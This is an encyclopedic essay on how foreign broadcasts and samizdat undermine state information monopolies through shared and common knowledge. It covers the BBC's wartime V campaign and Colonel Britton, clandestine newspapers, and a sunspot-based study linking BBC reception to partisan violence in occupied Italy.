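# Foreign broadcasting and samizdat against state information monopolies

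## How an information monopoly keeps people from knowing what others know

Foreign broadcasting and samizdat get news and writing past a ruler who controls the press. Foreign stations broadcast to people whose rulers keep information from them, as the BBC did to German-occupied Europe and Radio Free Europe did to Poland and Hungary. Samizdat is the Russian word for uncensored texts that Soviet readers copied, usually on typewriters with carbon paper, and passed on. Many East Germans watched West German television, and smugglers have carried films and USB drives into North Korea. It is unclear how much any of this could achieve in a country where AI systems ran every newspaper, telephone line and chatbot. That depends on what a ruler gains by controlling those channels, which includes more than keeping facts from people.

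An information monopoly is control by one ruler, such as a party, a dictator or an occupying army, of all the lawful channels through which people in a territory get public information. Domestic channels are media run or supervised from inside the territory, such as the press, radio, television, the telephone network, the internet and chatbots. Friedrich and Brzezinski (1965), in *The Totalitarian Syndrome*, a passage from their book *Totalitarian Dictatorship and Autocracy*, counted "near complete control of all means of effective mass communication" among six traits of totalitarian rule, along with a single party and a secret police. Control need not be complete, because a ruler can tolerate some leakage. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), a paper on political censorship in language models, draws on political scientist Margaret Roberts's 2018 finding that censors can be effective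 by making information tiresome to obtain, because many people give up even though determined users find a way around the obstacle.

Most obviously, a state information monopoly withholds facts. When soldiers fire on a crowd two towns away, the evening news might cover the harvest instead. But people can still learn facts in other ways, and they know about some things firsthand, such as a meat shortage. It is harder to learn that others have the facts too. Someone who hears of the shooting from a lorry driver does not learn who else has heard. The monopoly also withholds a signal for when to act, a day and hour at which each person can expect the rest to turn out.

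A Soviet joke illustrates the difference between knowing something and knowing that others know it. The psychologist Steven Pinker retells it in *Why Authoritarians Fear Common Knowledge*, an excerpt from his 2025 book. A man hands out leaflets at the Moscow railway station until the KGB, the security police, arrest him and discover that the sheets are blank. He asks them what there is to write when it is so obvious. On Pinker's reading, the man let passers-by see that discontent existed and that others saw it too, without spreading any information about the regime.

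### Private, shared and common knowledge

Private knowledge is something a person knows without knowing whether others know it. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) gives the example of apartment residents who each look through a crack in the drapes and see someone vandalise the courtyard. They all know what happened, but each might suppose that nobody else was watching.

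Shared knowledge is something many people know, each with good reason to believe that many others know it too. People can know of a shooting and approve of it, so a shared grievance also requires that many people object to what they know. Each must have good reason to believe that many others object too. Mistakes about what others think are common even where the press is free. *Rational Ritual* (2001), by the game theorist Michael Chwe, cites a 1972 survey in which 15 percent of white Americans favoured racial segregation, while 72 percent believed that most whites in their area did. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Under an information monopoly, people have even less to correct such mistakes with, because there are no honest polls and a frank remark can get someone fired.

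Common knowledge, in the strict sense, means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. It matters in what Chwe calls a coordination problem, where each person wants to take part only if others do. In his example, two colleagues are at opposite ends of a crowded bus when a friend on the pavement invites them both for a drink. Each wants to get off only if the other does. If one sees the other look up but can't tell whether she saw him looking, he stays on. If their eyes had met, both would have got off. Chwe argues that rebellion has the same structure because a large crowd makes each person's arrest less likely and success more likely.

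A public announcement can change what people do even when everyone already knows what it says. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) presents an old puzzle about a picnic. Suppose two diners have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each sees the other's face but not her own. The cook announces that at least one face is dirty and that he will ring a bell repeatedly until the dirty ones have wiped. Both diners already knew that there was a dirty face. At the first ring neither moves, since each thinks the other may be the only one. Each then realizes that her own face must be dirty too, because the other would have wiped at once if she had seen only clean faces. At the second ring both wipe their faces. Without the announcement, neither could have reasoned this way, because neither knew that the other knew there was a dirty face.

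The obvious objection to requiring an endless chain of knowledge about others' knowledge is that nobody thinks through one. The strict requirement leads to an awkward conclusion in an example by the economist Ariel Rubinstein. As Chwe reports it, two people with ninety-nine levels of knowledge about each other's knowledge still fail to coordinate because they lack the hundredth. The same problem appears in an older story about two generals who will win only if they attack together, and who can communicate only by messengers whom the enemy may catch. One general sends word, the other confirms, and the first confirms the confirmation, but whoever wrote last can't be sure the message arrived. *Crisis without Collapse* (2026), a theoretical paper on why regimes persist, applies this to revolt and concludes that no number of private confirmations can replace a public event.

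Chwe argues that people recognise public situations from experience, as when two people's eyes meet, without working through an endless chain of "she knows that he knows". De Freitas and colleagues tested something close to this with 57 online participants, who watched cartoons of two security guards and a spilled cup of coffee. When the guards stood in the open and saw each other see the spill, 89.5 percent of participants agreed that such a chain would hold at any length. When shelves hid the guards from each other, 17.5 percent agreed. The samples are small, and in a companion study with written stories the figure for public events was only 63.3 percent. The participants who agreed about the hidden guards were wrong, so some people assume that what they have seen must be widely known, and a few secret listeners to a foreign station might make the same mistake.

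Beliefs about what others know also change what people choose to do. *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues, 2014) reports experiments in which participants chose between a safe option and a riskier one that paid only if a partner took it too. In one version, a baker decides whether to make hot dog buns, which are worth making only if the butcher makes hot dogs. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge*, about 10 percent took the risk when each knew the day's price privately, and just under half did when a messenger had also told them something of what the partner knew. Even more did when the information came over a loudspeaker that everyone could hear. The percentages do not carry over to strikes, because a striker who guesses wrong may lose her freedom while a baker loses only some profit,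 but the ordering probably does. The results also suggest that many people will act on some shared knowledge, even without full common knowledge.

### A factory with a hundred workers

In a hypothetical factory of 100 workers, 60 have separately heard that police shot four people at a nearby mill. Every worker who knows of the shooting would strike, but only if at least 50 others would. Each of the 60 guesses that about 10 others know, so she expects at most 10 others to strike and goes to work. Yet if all 60 walked out, each would have 59 others beside her. Enough workers know of the shooting and are willing to strike, but the strike fails because they do not know how many others have heard.

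Now someone slips a leaflet about the shooting into every coat pocket overnight. All 100 workers read it alone and burn it, so the number who know rises from 60 to 100. But each worker cannot tell whether there were five copies or a hundred. She may raise her guess of how many know from 10 to 20, and nobody strikes. A leaflet can have more effect if it looks printed on a press, because readers then infer that many copies were made.

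If someone instead chalks the same words on the wall beside the gate, where the whole shift passes at six in the morning, all 100 workers again learn of the shooting. But each also sees the others reading, and sees that they have noticed her reading too.

| | Workers who know | Others whom each worker thinks know | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 10 | No strike |
| Secret leaflet in every pocket | 100 | 20 | No strike |
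| Words chalked on the wall | 100 | Nearly all | A strike can succeed |

A walkout that could succeed may still not happen, because if each worker expects the rest to stay at their benches, staying is sensible. The workers need a shared time to act, and they have one if the chalked line ends with "Thursday noon". Sometimes people know the time without anyone announcing it. In Leipzig, in East Germany, the Nikolai Church held peace prayers every Monday from five to six, beginning in 1982, and Chwe describes how townspeople came to know that a crowd would leave the church at about six. For years fewer than a thousand people demonstrated at that time, but in October 1989 as many as 325,000 did.

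The example also assumes that workers know one another's minds, which real workers do not. Words chalked on a wall prove only that one person is angry. If others add strokes underneath, and there are 55 by the next morning, a worker who drew one can count 54 more. The strokes are a visible response, a sign by which people show one another that they have received a message. They are imperfect evidence, because one person or a police agent can draw many strokes, and drawing one does not commit anyone to strike.

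Suppose a strike succeeds if at least 50 others walk out, and that a successful strike is worth 1 to a worker, staying at work 0, and a failed strike, with arrest, minus 9. If *p* is the probability that at least 50 others walk out, striking is the better choice only when *p* is greater than 9(1 − *p*), so *p* must exceed 0.9. If the penalty doubles to 18, she must be almost 95 percent sure. Harsh punishment therefore works partly by making people need to be surer that others will join before they act.

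Governments often behave as though they understood this. Egypt held the price of a loaf of bread constant for nearly thirty years, and when President Sadat tried to raise it in 1977, major riots followed. Officials later made the loaves gradually smaller and quietly replaced some of the wheat flour with cheaper corn. Chwe points out that each buyer could notice the change in her own loaf without knowing how many others had noticed it in theirs. Some buyers may not have noticed at all, so the case illustrates the argument but doesn't prove it. Pinker writes that Chinese censors allow criticism of the government but remove posts that might bring people together, including posts by people who oppose the protest they mention. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* concludes more generally that information endangers such rulers when it creates shared expectations that people can act on.

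### Outside and hand-copied channels

People have broken information monopolies with two kinds of channel. An outside channel, such as a foreign radio station or a smuggled recording, has a sender beyond the ruler's reach. A hand-copied channel consists of typescripts, tapes or USB drives that readers copy and pass on themselves.

Listeners to a foreign broadcast usually know more about the rest of the audience than readers of samizdat do. In 1996 a firm working for Bob Dole's presidential campaign telephoned more than ten thousand Iowa voters to attack a rival's tax plan, and a spokesman defended the calls as the same message as the campaign's television commercials. Chwe replies that a viewer of a commercial knows that others are watching it, while a voter who gets a call has little idea whether anyone else did. Similarly, each listener to a foreign broadcast knows that anyone with a radio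 could have heard it, though not how many dared to. A reader of a samizdat typescript knows who gave it to her and whom she gave it to, but has to guess at the rest of the chain unless the text is already famous.

Foreign broadcasting and samizdat must each meet four requirements before they can turn a private grievance into a shared one. The first is a sender or copier whom the ruler cannot silence. Distance protects a transmitter in London, while typists inside the country are protected, if at all, by being numerous and hard to find. Each typist also runs a risk that a London announcer does not.

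People also need a means of reception that the ruler cannot control. A shortwave radio works until the police confiscate it or the government jams the station by transmitting noise on its frequency. A smuggled USB drive is useless without a device that can open it. Paper can be read without any equipment, which is one reason carbon-copied typescripts stayed in use for so long.

The audience must have a reason to trust the source. Truth hardly matters for some purposes. The philosopher David Lewis observed that two friends who lose each other in the subway might meet at a certain station because of a story one of them made up, as long as both remember it. But someone who risks prison over a shooting will want to know that it happened. She must also think that her neighbours believe it, so a ruler who cannot make people doubt a radio station may still gain by making them doubt that others trust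 it.

The fourth requirement, a visible response, is the hardest to meet because the police can see whatever the neighbours can. One solution is a sign that also has an innocent meaning. Enslaved people in the American South, whom the law forbade to gather in groups of five or more without a white observer, sang openly of Canaan and meant the North and freedom. Pinker notes that protesters in more recent autocracies have clapped, opened umbrellas or set their phones to ring all at once, often hoping to goad the authorities into arresting people for something harmless. Another is a sign so quick to make that the police seldom catch anyone, such as the V that people in occupied Europe chalked on walls in 1941.

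## The BBC and the V campaign in occupied Europe

By the summer of 1940 Germany had conquered Poland, Norway, Denmark, the Netherlands, Belgium and much of France. German censors or local collaborators decided what newspapers printed and radio stations broadcast. The British Broadcasting Corporation (BBC) became the main outside source of information for these countries. Its European Service broadcast in their own languages, often with exiles at the microphone. Programmes for Belgium, in French and Dutch, began in September 1940. Nine-tenths of the European Service's output was news, according to *Voices in the Darkness* (Lean, 1943), a book by one of the BBC's wartime broadcasters.

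Nobody in London knew how many people were listening or whether they believed what they heard. Streatfield's secret official history, *The Major Developments in Political Warfare Throughout the War, 1938-1945* (1949), cites a lecture in which Major-General Sir Ian Jacob said that the BBC doubted its own effect until the Allied landings in Italy and Normandy. The BBC then learned that very wide audiences had come to trust it, probably because it had been objective early in the war, when it had many British defeats to report.

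### What listening cost

A German decree of 1 September 1939 made listening to foreign stations a crime punishable by prison. People who passed on what they had heard faced harsher terms and, in the gravest cases, execution. Early in 1942 Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister, wrote in the weekly *Das Reich* about two recent death sentences and a number of sentences to forced labour, and complained that some Germans still would not learn. Streatfield quotes him as evidence that the broadcasts were getting through.

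The Germans extended the ban to the countries they occupied and then began confiscating radios. In the Netherlands they forbade listening to foreign stations in July 1940, and in May 1943 they ordered people to hand in their radios. In Norway, in the autumn of 1941, they confiscated the sets of nearly everyone outside the Norwegian Nazi party. *The War of Words* (Briggs, 1970) cites a report that they seized 500 sets in the small Czech town of Tábor in 1941. Each set had probably served a family and some of its neighbours.

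Jamming took less effort than methods that required house searches, but listeners could counter it. In late September 1941 a BBC speaker explained how to get round jamming and how to build a frame aerial, a loop of wire that listeners could turn to pick up less of the noise.

Estimates of the audience are rough because listening was a crime and listeners had reason to hide it. Trumpess (2016), in *The BBC's Forgotten Wireless War*, and Boyle (2016), who wrote a book about the V campaign, both give a figure of 15 million for Germany itself, but Trumpess applies it to the audience of 1941 and Boyle to daily listening at the end of the war. The BBC also received letters from listeners in occupied countries, who were presumably among the keenest.

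### The stay-at-home hour and the first Vs

The broadcasters in London also wanted their audience to respond publicly. The Free French, the followers of General Charles de Gaulle, asked people in France to stay at home on New Year's Day 1941. Trumpess calls this the Stay-at-Home Hour and describes it as a way to gauge how many people were listening. Taking part was safe, because the police could hardly arrest people for not going out. But participants could see only their own street, and streets are often quiet on New Year's Day, so they could not easily tell whether others had joined in. Radio Solidarity, an underground station in Poland, later asked its listeners to flash their lights, which their neighbours could see.

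On 14 January, two weeks after the stay-at-home hour, Victor de Laveleye, who organised the BBC's Belgian programmes, proposed the letter V as a rallying emblem. It begins *victoire*, French for victory, and *vrijheid*, Flemish for freedom, so speakers of both languages could use it. It also begins the English word "victory". De Laveleye had only Belgium in mind, but French people were listening too. On 22 January the BBC received a letter from a Channel port in occupied France describing little Vs appearing on all sides. In February someone in Normandy wrote that they had gone out to chalk Vs as soon as the Belgians had their sign. In Belgium people changed the initials on posters of the VNV, a pro-German Flemish organisation, to VVV, and added RAF for Britain's Royal Air Force.

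A person could draw an unsigned V in a few seconds and be gone before anyone read it. Like the words chalked beside the factory gate, it was visible to everyone in the street. Because the idea had come from the BBC, each V suggested that somebody nearby had listened to it or knew somebody who had. But as with the strokes on the factory wall, nobody could be sure how many people had drawn the Vs.

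The Germans could not find the people who chalked the V's, so they punished others. An American correspondent at Vichy, the seat of the French government that collaborated with Germany, cabled on 24 March that the Germans had severely punished the town of Moulins because of anti-German inscriptions. In Paris, *Le Petit Parisien* announced in early April that 6,200 notices had gone out to property owners, concierges and others, holding them responsible for any writing on their walls. Anonymity therefore protected the people who drew the V's partly at the expense of those who looked after the walls. The announcement also gave Parisians an official figure that hinted at how common the inscriptions were, which they could not have learned by walking around.

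The American magazine Time reported that summer that 6,000 people in France had been arrested for distributing paper Vs. The figure is so close to the 6,200 notices to property owners that it may be a garbled report of those notices.

Some of the people drawing Vs wondered what the sign was for. In a letter that reached the BBC on 2 May, someone in unoccupied France asked what people who spoke of revolt could do without weapons, and added that they still had chalk.

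### Colonel Britton

The BBC broadcast a special French programme on the V on 22 March and a Dutch one on 9 April, and a month later the whole European Service took it up. Douglas Ritchie, an assistant news editor in his thirties, pushed hardest for this. He had written in January that Britain should mobilise an "underground army" and let the Germans know about it. In a paper of 4 May he predicted that when the government gave the word, the BBC would cause riots and destruction in every city in Europe. A committee he chaired first met on 26 May. Briggs notes that Ritchie knew little or nothing about the Special Operations Executive (SOE), Britain's secret service for organising sabotage.

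On 6 June Ritchie began broadcasting as Colonel Britton, whose identity the BBC kept secret until 1945. An American reporter who got permission to interview the colonel had to do so through a tall partition. The talks were in English, on the service for English-speaking listeners in Europe, partly because Ritchie's superior found that programme easier to influence than the foreign-language ones, which had links to various government departments. Few people on the Continent could follow him directly. Critics inside the BBC estimated that 9 percent of the Dutch, 8 percent of Norwegians and 1.5 percent of the French spoke English. But the Ashburton Guardian's *Colonel Britton* (1945), a report from the day his name became public, states that announcers repeated his messages in continental languages.

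According to Boyle, Britton read out letters from occupied countries each week and named collaborators, with their addresses. The letters mattered because they gave listeners shared knowledge. A man in Marseilles couldn't see the walls of Rotterdam, but he could hear them described from London and know that other listeners were hearing the same description. Listeners could not check these descriptions, though, and the BBC chose which letters to read and had good reason to favor the defiant ones.

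Ritchie's committee also suggested small ways to be a nuisance. People could travel more to strain the railways, eat more to upset the rationing, and misuse official forms. BBC speakers had already urged the French to hoard nickel coins. Unlike a strike, these acts don't require people to know who else is taking part, and their effects add up even if each person believes she is alone.

### The V as a sound

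In Morse code, V is three short signals and a long one, the same rhythm as the four notes that open Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. Boyle credits John Rayner, the only committee member from outside the BBC, with noticing the match. The BBC broadcast the Morse signal followed by the Beethoven on 27 June. The next day it began playing the rhythm on drums between programmes throughout the European Service.

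Announcers then told listeners how to make the sound in daily life. Teachers could clap it to call a class to order, and blacksmiths could hammer it on the anvil. Time lists door knocks, calls to waiters and car horns, along with two silent signs, a knife and fork crossed into a V and a clock stopped at five past eleven. By 6 July there was a story that Radio Hilversum, a Dutch station under German control, had played records of the Fifth Symphony "in error".

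A knock on a door left the police nothing to photograph and put no concierge at risk, but it was much weaker evidence than a written V that someone listened to London. Four knocks might come from a friend who did, or from the postman. The more innocent a sign looked to the police, the less the neighbours could conclude from it.

### A date for the V army

Ritchie next tried to get everyone to act at the same time. His committee planned a demonstration in Paris for 14 July, the French national holiday, and on 4 July he told his underground army to lie low until then. The Ministry of Information objected, and so did de Gaulle and some other allied governments in London, who did not want the campaign to start with France. Ritchie had to move the date to 20 July, but he presented the change as a military decision. On 19 July a writer in a Dutch collaborationist newspaper mocked the BBC for announcing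 an important event and then postponing it, and added that a few thousand police could restore order anyway.

In his message, Winston Churchill, the prime minister, called the V a symbol of the "unconquerable will" of the occupied peoples and urged them to keep refusing to collaborate. Briggs dates the broadcast to 19 July. *Silent Warfare* (1941), a report from London in the Auckland Star dated 20 July, describes Britton reading the message just after Big Ben struck midnight, so it went out on the night of 19–20 July.

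Britton then told his listeners that men and women all over Europe were dedicating themselves to the fight at that moment, and that millions of new Vs would appear within minutes. He was telling each listener in a dark room about all the others, and they could check some of it in the morning by looking at the walls. He had also given them a set time, which the factory workers in the earlier example had needed before they could strike. But he asked only for more Vs at that time, and the army was to stay disciplined and wait for word.

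### The Germans adopt the V

The Germans had been trying to suppress the V sign, but in mid-July they claimed it as their own. On 16 July German home radio broadcast Wilhelm Furtwängler conducting Beethoven's Fifth Symphony. The next day Hans Fritzsche, a leading radio commentator, told his listeners that V stood for *Viktoria*, an old German victory cry. *Time* pointed out that the ordinary German word for victory is *Sieg*. Prague got a Victoria Street, and a thirty-foot banner was hung on the queen's palace in Amsterdam. The banner claimed that Germany was winning for Europe on all fronts, and the Anne Frank House's *V for Victory* records the same text on street posters.

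The German takeover of the V was clumsy in places. One day after Fritzsche's talk, Gudbrand Lunde, the propaganda minister in Norway's collaborationist government, was still attacking Norwegians who scribbled Vs as servants of foreign masters. On 22 July a speaker on German home radio accused a British minister of trying to steal the German V, but on 27 July an English-language station in Bremen admitted that the English had started the campaign.

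| Place | The V after mid-July 1941, according to Briggs |
|---|---|
| Unoccupied France | Support for Britain |
| Paris | A German sign, with a huge V on the Eiffel Tower |
| Netherlands | White Vs for pro-British groups, orange for pro-German ones |
| Norway | German streamers outside the main hotels; Norwegians added "H7" to their own Vs |
| Poland | Large Vs on newspaper front pages, by German order |

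Time thought that Goebbels had blundered, because the Germans could no longer forbid a sign they were using themselves. A German court did acquit a Warsaw resident accused of pasting a V on a stranger's case. Briggs concludes that German skill neutralised the V and left people confused for weeks about what it meant. Both judgments can be right. A legal V was safer to draw, but a V on a Paris wall, which before July had shown that someone was against the Germans, might now be the work of a German soldier.

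People made the V a sign of resistance again by adding something the Germans could not copy. Norwegians added "H7" for Haakon VII, their king in exile, and people elsewhere wrote "RAF" beside the V. But nobody could pass these additions off as loyal, so they were as dangerous as the V had been in the spring, before the Germans' own use of it briefly protected people.

### Why the campaign ended

The British government and Ritchie had never agreed on the purpose of the V campaign. On 22 July 1941 a minister told the House of Commons that the Ministry of Information regarded it as a sort of "Lift up your heart" signal to the oppressed (Hansard, 1941), whereas Ritchie thought he was raising an army. Officials were content to let him encourage people but objected when he began to give orders.

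In the first complaint, Rex Leeper, a senior propaganda official, argued that SOE alone should run subversive propaganda and that the BBC should not act on its own. SOE was by then dropping agents into Poland and France and did not want to share its plans with a broadcaster. In September 1941 the government created the Political Warfare Executive (PWE) to direct propaganda to enemy and occupied countries. Ritchie's committee met for the last time on 1 October, and a PWE committee replaced it.

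Others doubted that one voice could speak to all of Europe. Elizabeth Barker had told her colleague Ritchie in May 1941 that ways of resisting varied greatly from country to country. She suggested starting with separate exercises suited to each people, then telling each country about the others' efforts so that a common feeling could grow. Darsie Gillie of the BBC's French programmes worried that pan-European talks would miss the mood in France. According to Briggs, many people at the BBC shared such views by the end of the year.

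The most serious objection was that people might act too soon and be killed. Army and navy officers expected a long war and knew that Britain could not land on the Continent in the near future, so a rising would have had no help. A foreign broadcast is a poor way to signal to only some people, because everyone can hear it, including those with no weapons or organisation. Misunderstandings happened even without a call to rise. When British commandos raided the port of St Nazaire in March 1942, local people took the raid for an invasion because nobody had told them otherwise. Streatfield counts this as a defeat for political warfare. That summer so many French people expected an invasion that PWE had to change its approach.

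Boyle adds a domestic motive. Britton had urged workers in German-run factories to go slow, and some officials feared that militant railway workers in Britain would do the same.

Ritchie complained in December 1941 that PWE's regional directors were killing the campaign while claiming to support it. Briggs thinks he was right, though people above the directors were also responsible. PWE ended the talks in May 1942. Brendan Bracken, the Minister of Information, told Parliament in March 1943 that they had stopped some ten months earlier (Hansard, 1943).

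Some of Ritchie's ideas outlived his broadcasts. His go-slow appeal had gone out in August 1941, with a "Tortoise Day" on 15 September, and in March 1942 the Chiefs of Staff, Britain's senior commanders, let PWE add a campaign of undetectable sabotage. For a year from the autumn of 1942, the open broadcasts encouraged people to disrupt transport. The idea of a European army that would rise on the word of one man in London disappeared. The commanders wanted slow, hidden damage, which people could do without meeting, and wanted organised groups to save open action for Allied military operations.

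### Claims of success and the evidence

At the time, the BBC and its admirers made large claims for the V campaign. On 26 July 1941 Britton announced that the V army had "imposed its will" on the Germans. BBC analysts heard that German troops in some places had stayed in barracks on 14 July and concluded that the campaign had forced German propaganda into a major blunder. When the BBC revealed in 1945 that Britton was Ritchie, it claimed that the V sound had seriously alarmed the Germans and led them to close parts of the French coast. Briggs finds the claim about the barracks exaggerated. German commanders may also have had other reasons for caution on a French national holiday.

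Historians can document that people heard the appeal and answered it within days. Letters from several parts of France describe Vs on walls, roads and telegraph poles. These letters came from enthusiasts, but the Germans' actions support them. The occupiers sent out thousands of notices about the graffiti and hung a V on the Eiffel Tower, which they would not have done if hardly anyone had noticed the campaign.

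It is much harder to show that the V made people do anything else. When the BBC tried to find out in October 1941, its analysts could not tell whether the unrest in the Czech lands was spontaneous, timed by local leaders, or prompted by radio from Moscow or London. They did claim that the V had strongly influenced events in Croatia. Briggs calls this naive, because they barely understood Yugoslavia's rival resistance movements and Britton's advice was mild compared with the fighting there.

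The order of events also counts against large claims for the V campaign. Workers in Amsterdam staged mass strikes in February 1941, before the BBC had made any Dutch programmes about the V. Communists played a leading part in the strikes, which gave the strikers a local organisation. Historians of the occupation find fewer expressions of anti-German feeling in the Netherlands after the Germans put the strikes down than in the ten months before, even though the V was spreading. The growth of sabotage in the second half of 1941 coincides with the German invasion of the Soviet Union on 22 June, which brought Communists across Europe into the resistance. Briggs considers the invasion so important that it pushes the V campaign into the margin of history.

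A familiar date seems to have helped bring people out. A photograph in Lean's book shows a demonstration in Lyons on 14 July 1942 that, according to the caption, de Gaulle organised from London. Lyons was still outside the German zone, and many French people would have expected others to be in the streets that day anyway.

Streatfield explains that the question stayed open for so long because most of the surviving evidence on political warfare concerns how many people heard a broadcast or read a leaflet, and little of it concerns what they did next. Researchers have since looked for an answer by comparing places where the BBC's signal was stronger or weaker, which the agencies of the time could not do. Records from the time support a smaller claim, that for about six months the BBC gave people in several occupied countries an easy way to show one another that they were listening, until the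 Germans spoiled the V sign by adopting it.

### Newspapers made from BBC bulletins

A V could show passers-by that someone nearby was listening to the BBC, but it did not give them the news. People who had lost their radios needed others to listen for them. According to Streatfield, BBC programmes and secret British broadcasts supplied most of the material for western Europe's clandestine newspapers. Someone with a hidden set took down the bulletin, a typist or printer copied it, and friends passed the copies along.

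Circulating typed copies of broadcasts made confiscating radios less effective. If a typist makes eight copies and ten people read each, one hidden radio can serve eighty readers, and the police have to find it among all the houses in the town. The danger fell mostly on the listener and the typist, who could be caught with a radio, a typewriter and a pile of paper, while each reader ran a modest risk.

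The BBC adapted its output to these papers. Its chronology, *1940s*, records the first daily news bulletin in Morse for the resistance on 22 March 1942. A trained operator can take down Morse letter by letter, often through interference that would drown out speech. On 12 July 1943, two months after the Dutch were ordered to give up their radios, the BBC started a special news service for editors of resistance newspapers.

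Leaflets dropped from the air were a poor substitute for broadcasts. For most of the war, British aircraft dropped them only during other missions, so the texts had to be general enough to suit almost any reader. Many fell in empty countryside, and some fell in the North Sea.

Readers of a typed bulletin, unlike listeners, could not check the text against the radio and had to trust whoever had typed it. Some of the news also came from British "black" stations that pretended to broadcast from inside France. But a reader who knew that her sheet came from the BBC could assume that groups in other towns were copying the same bulletin, and so guess that strangers had the same news. She could not have guessed this from a text by a single local author.

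The Germans also occupied the Channel Islands, which belong to the British Crown. They confiscated radios in Guernsey in June 1942, but a few islanders kept typing a news sheet from BBC bulletins until their arrest in February 1944. The Germans deported five of them, and two died in captivity.

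## Measured effects of BBC broadcasts on resistance in Italy and Germany

Even in towns where many people listened to the BBC and many resisted the Germans, it is hard to tell whether the broadcasts encouraged resistance. People who already hated the occupation had the most reason to tune in, and something else, such as a strong local Communist organisation, could have led to both. Nobody knows how many people listened in each town either, and even national estimates vary widely. *Bombs, Broadcasts and Resistance* (Adena, Enikolopov et al., 2020), a study of wartime Germany, cites a Gestapo estimate that about a million people heard the BBC's Christmas programme in 1941. In 1944 the BBC guessed that 10 to 15 million Germans were listening.

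Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues (2020) found only one wartime survey of listeners in Italy for *War of the Waves*. Social scientists working for the Allied armies carried it out in Sicily in the autumn of 1943, a few months after the Allies took the island. Sixty-one percent of respondents said they had listened to the BBC, on average 18 times a month. Asked which station was the most credible, 22 percent named the BBC and 47 percent named Radio Palermo, which the Allies ran from a captured studio. Among those who had listened to Italian state radio or German stations, 66 percent were interested in the music and 7 percent in the news. Respondents may have wanted to please the occupying army, and the high score of its own station may be a sign of that. The survey also covers a region that the Allies freed before the partisan war began.

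### Sunspots and the BBC signal in Italy

By October 1943 the Allies held southern Italy. The Germans occupied the rest with the help of Italian fascists loyal to Mussolini, and Italian partisans fought both. There were a few thousand active partisans that autumn and tens of thousands a year later. They were organized in small brigades that had trouble coordinating. The BBC's Italian service, which Italians called Radio Londra, was by then on the air for more than four hours a day.

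The BBC's signal reached Italy by bouncing off the ionosphere, a layer of the upper atmosphere that the sun's energy charges electrically. Reception was better when there were few sunspots, dark patches on the sun's surface whose number rises and falls with the sun's activity. The improvement varied by place because a bounced wave comes down in some areas, skips others and may bounce again off the ground. A month with few sunspots could therefore improve reception more in one town than in another for reasons unrelated to politics, and the BBC could not predict which town would benefit more.

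Gagliarducci and colleagues used sunspot records and the position and power of the BBC's transmitters to calculate its late-evening signal each month in 5,873 municipalities. They left out shortwave because the cheap sets most Italians owned could not receive it. They followed each municipality for up to a year, from ten months before the Allies freed the provincial capital until one month after.

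Their regression relates the number of violent episodes in a municipality each month to the strength of the BBC signal in that month and the one before, controlling for the weather and for municipality and month fixed effects. The municipality effects account for everything about a place that stayed the same, such as its mountains or pre-war politics, and the month effects account for everything that affected the whole country at once, such as the general course of the war. If reception improved by three decibels in one valley and by one decibel in another in the same month, the regression measures whether violence rose more in the first valley.

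If the analysis does not control for differences between municipalities, a stronger BBC signal is associated with less violence. Reception was best in the far north of Italy, closest to England, while the partisans did much of their fighting further south, near the front.

Gagliarducci and colleagues counted reprisals as a stand-in for partisan attacks, because no archive records the attacks month by month for every village. They used an atlas, compiled by Italian and German historians, of more than 5,500 episodes of violence by the Germans and the Italian fascists, with about 23,000 victims. From it they took the episodes connected with resistance, such as retaliations, round-ups and punitive expeditions.

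Reprisals are an imperfect measure of resistance. If partisans cut a telephone line and nobody suffered for it, the atlas has no entry. Some German units were far more brutal than others, so the same ambush might lead to a massacre in one valley and no reprisal in the next. The Germans might also have been reacting to the broadcasts themselves, for instance by punishing villages where they caught people listening.

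### The size of the effect

When the BBC signal was one standard deviation (about 5.4 decibels) stronger, the number of episodes rose by about three times the monthly average. That average was only 0.05 episodes per municipality, so the increase was roughly one more episode a month for every six municipalities. A method better suited to counts of rare events gives an increase of almost twice the average.

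Both figures assume a bigger change in reception than most places experienced, because the standard deviation includes the permanent difference between the north and the centre of Italy. The calculated signal in any one municipality changed by at most about 5 decibels from one March to the next, and much of that change was common to all municipalities. But the estimated effect is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times with signals calculated from the sunspots of later decades, and almost none of these false signals gave an estimate as large as the real one.

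| Type of episode | Monthly average per municipality | Increase with a signal one standard deviation stronger | Increase as a multiple of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All connected with resistance | 0.051 | 0.157 | 3.1 |
| With civilian victims | 0.024 | 0.108 | 4.5 |
| With partisan victims | 0.024 | 0.049 | 2.0 |
| Formal retaliations for partisan attacks | 0.012 | 0.027 | 2.3 |
| Unconnected with resistance | 0.010 | 0.022 (not statistically significant) | 2.1 |

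Civilians suffered most of the additional violence. When partisans acted on a broadcast, they attacked and then hid, and German units took revenge on unarmed villagers who might never have heard it.

The last row covers killings by retreating troops and violence with racial or gender motives. Gagliarducci and colleagues found no significant effect of the BBC signal on these, and they conclude that the Germans were responding to resistance rather than to British propaganda in general. However, the estimated increase, relative to its average, is about as large as the one for formal retaliations. It is less certain, but the two estimates are too close to rule out a general backlash.

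### Coded messages and the case for coordination

After its news bulletins, the BBC's Italian service often read out "special messages" such as "The hen laid an egg". Each phrase meant something only to a particular resistance group and its British handlers in the SOE. It might announce an airdrop of weapons that night, name a target for sabotage, or warn of an Allied bombing raid. A brigade that lost the radio signal on the evening of a drop could miss its weapons. Gagliarducci and colleagues know of no evidence that the Germans deciphered these messages.

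The researchers conclude that the BBC mainly coordinated people who were already fighting and did little to persuade others to join. Their main reason is that violence rose with current reception, while good reception over the previous two or four months made no measurable difference. Persuasion would presumably last longer than a month, whereas an order for a particular night is useless afterward. The effect was also about two-thirds larger around the time of liberation, when the Allies had most use for partisan attacks. When the researchers include every month of the occupation, the effect is smaller and no longer statistically significant.

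The timing shows that current reception mattered, but it doesn't rule out persuasion. The BBC had been broadcasting to Italy since 1939. If it had already turned a valley against Mussolini by the autumn of 1943, the comparison would have missed that influence because it controls for everything that stayed the same in each municipality.

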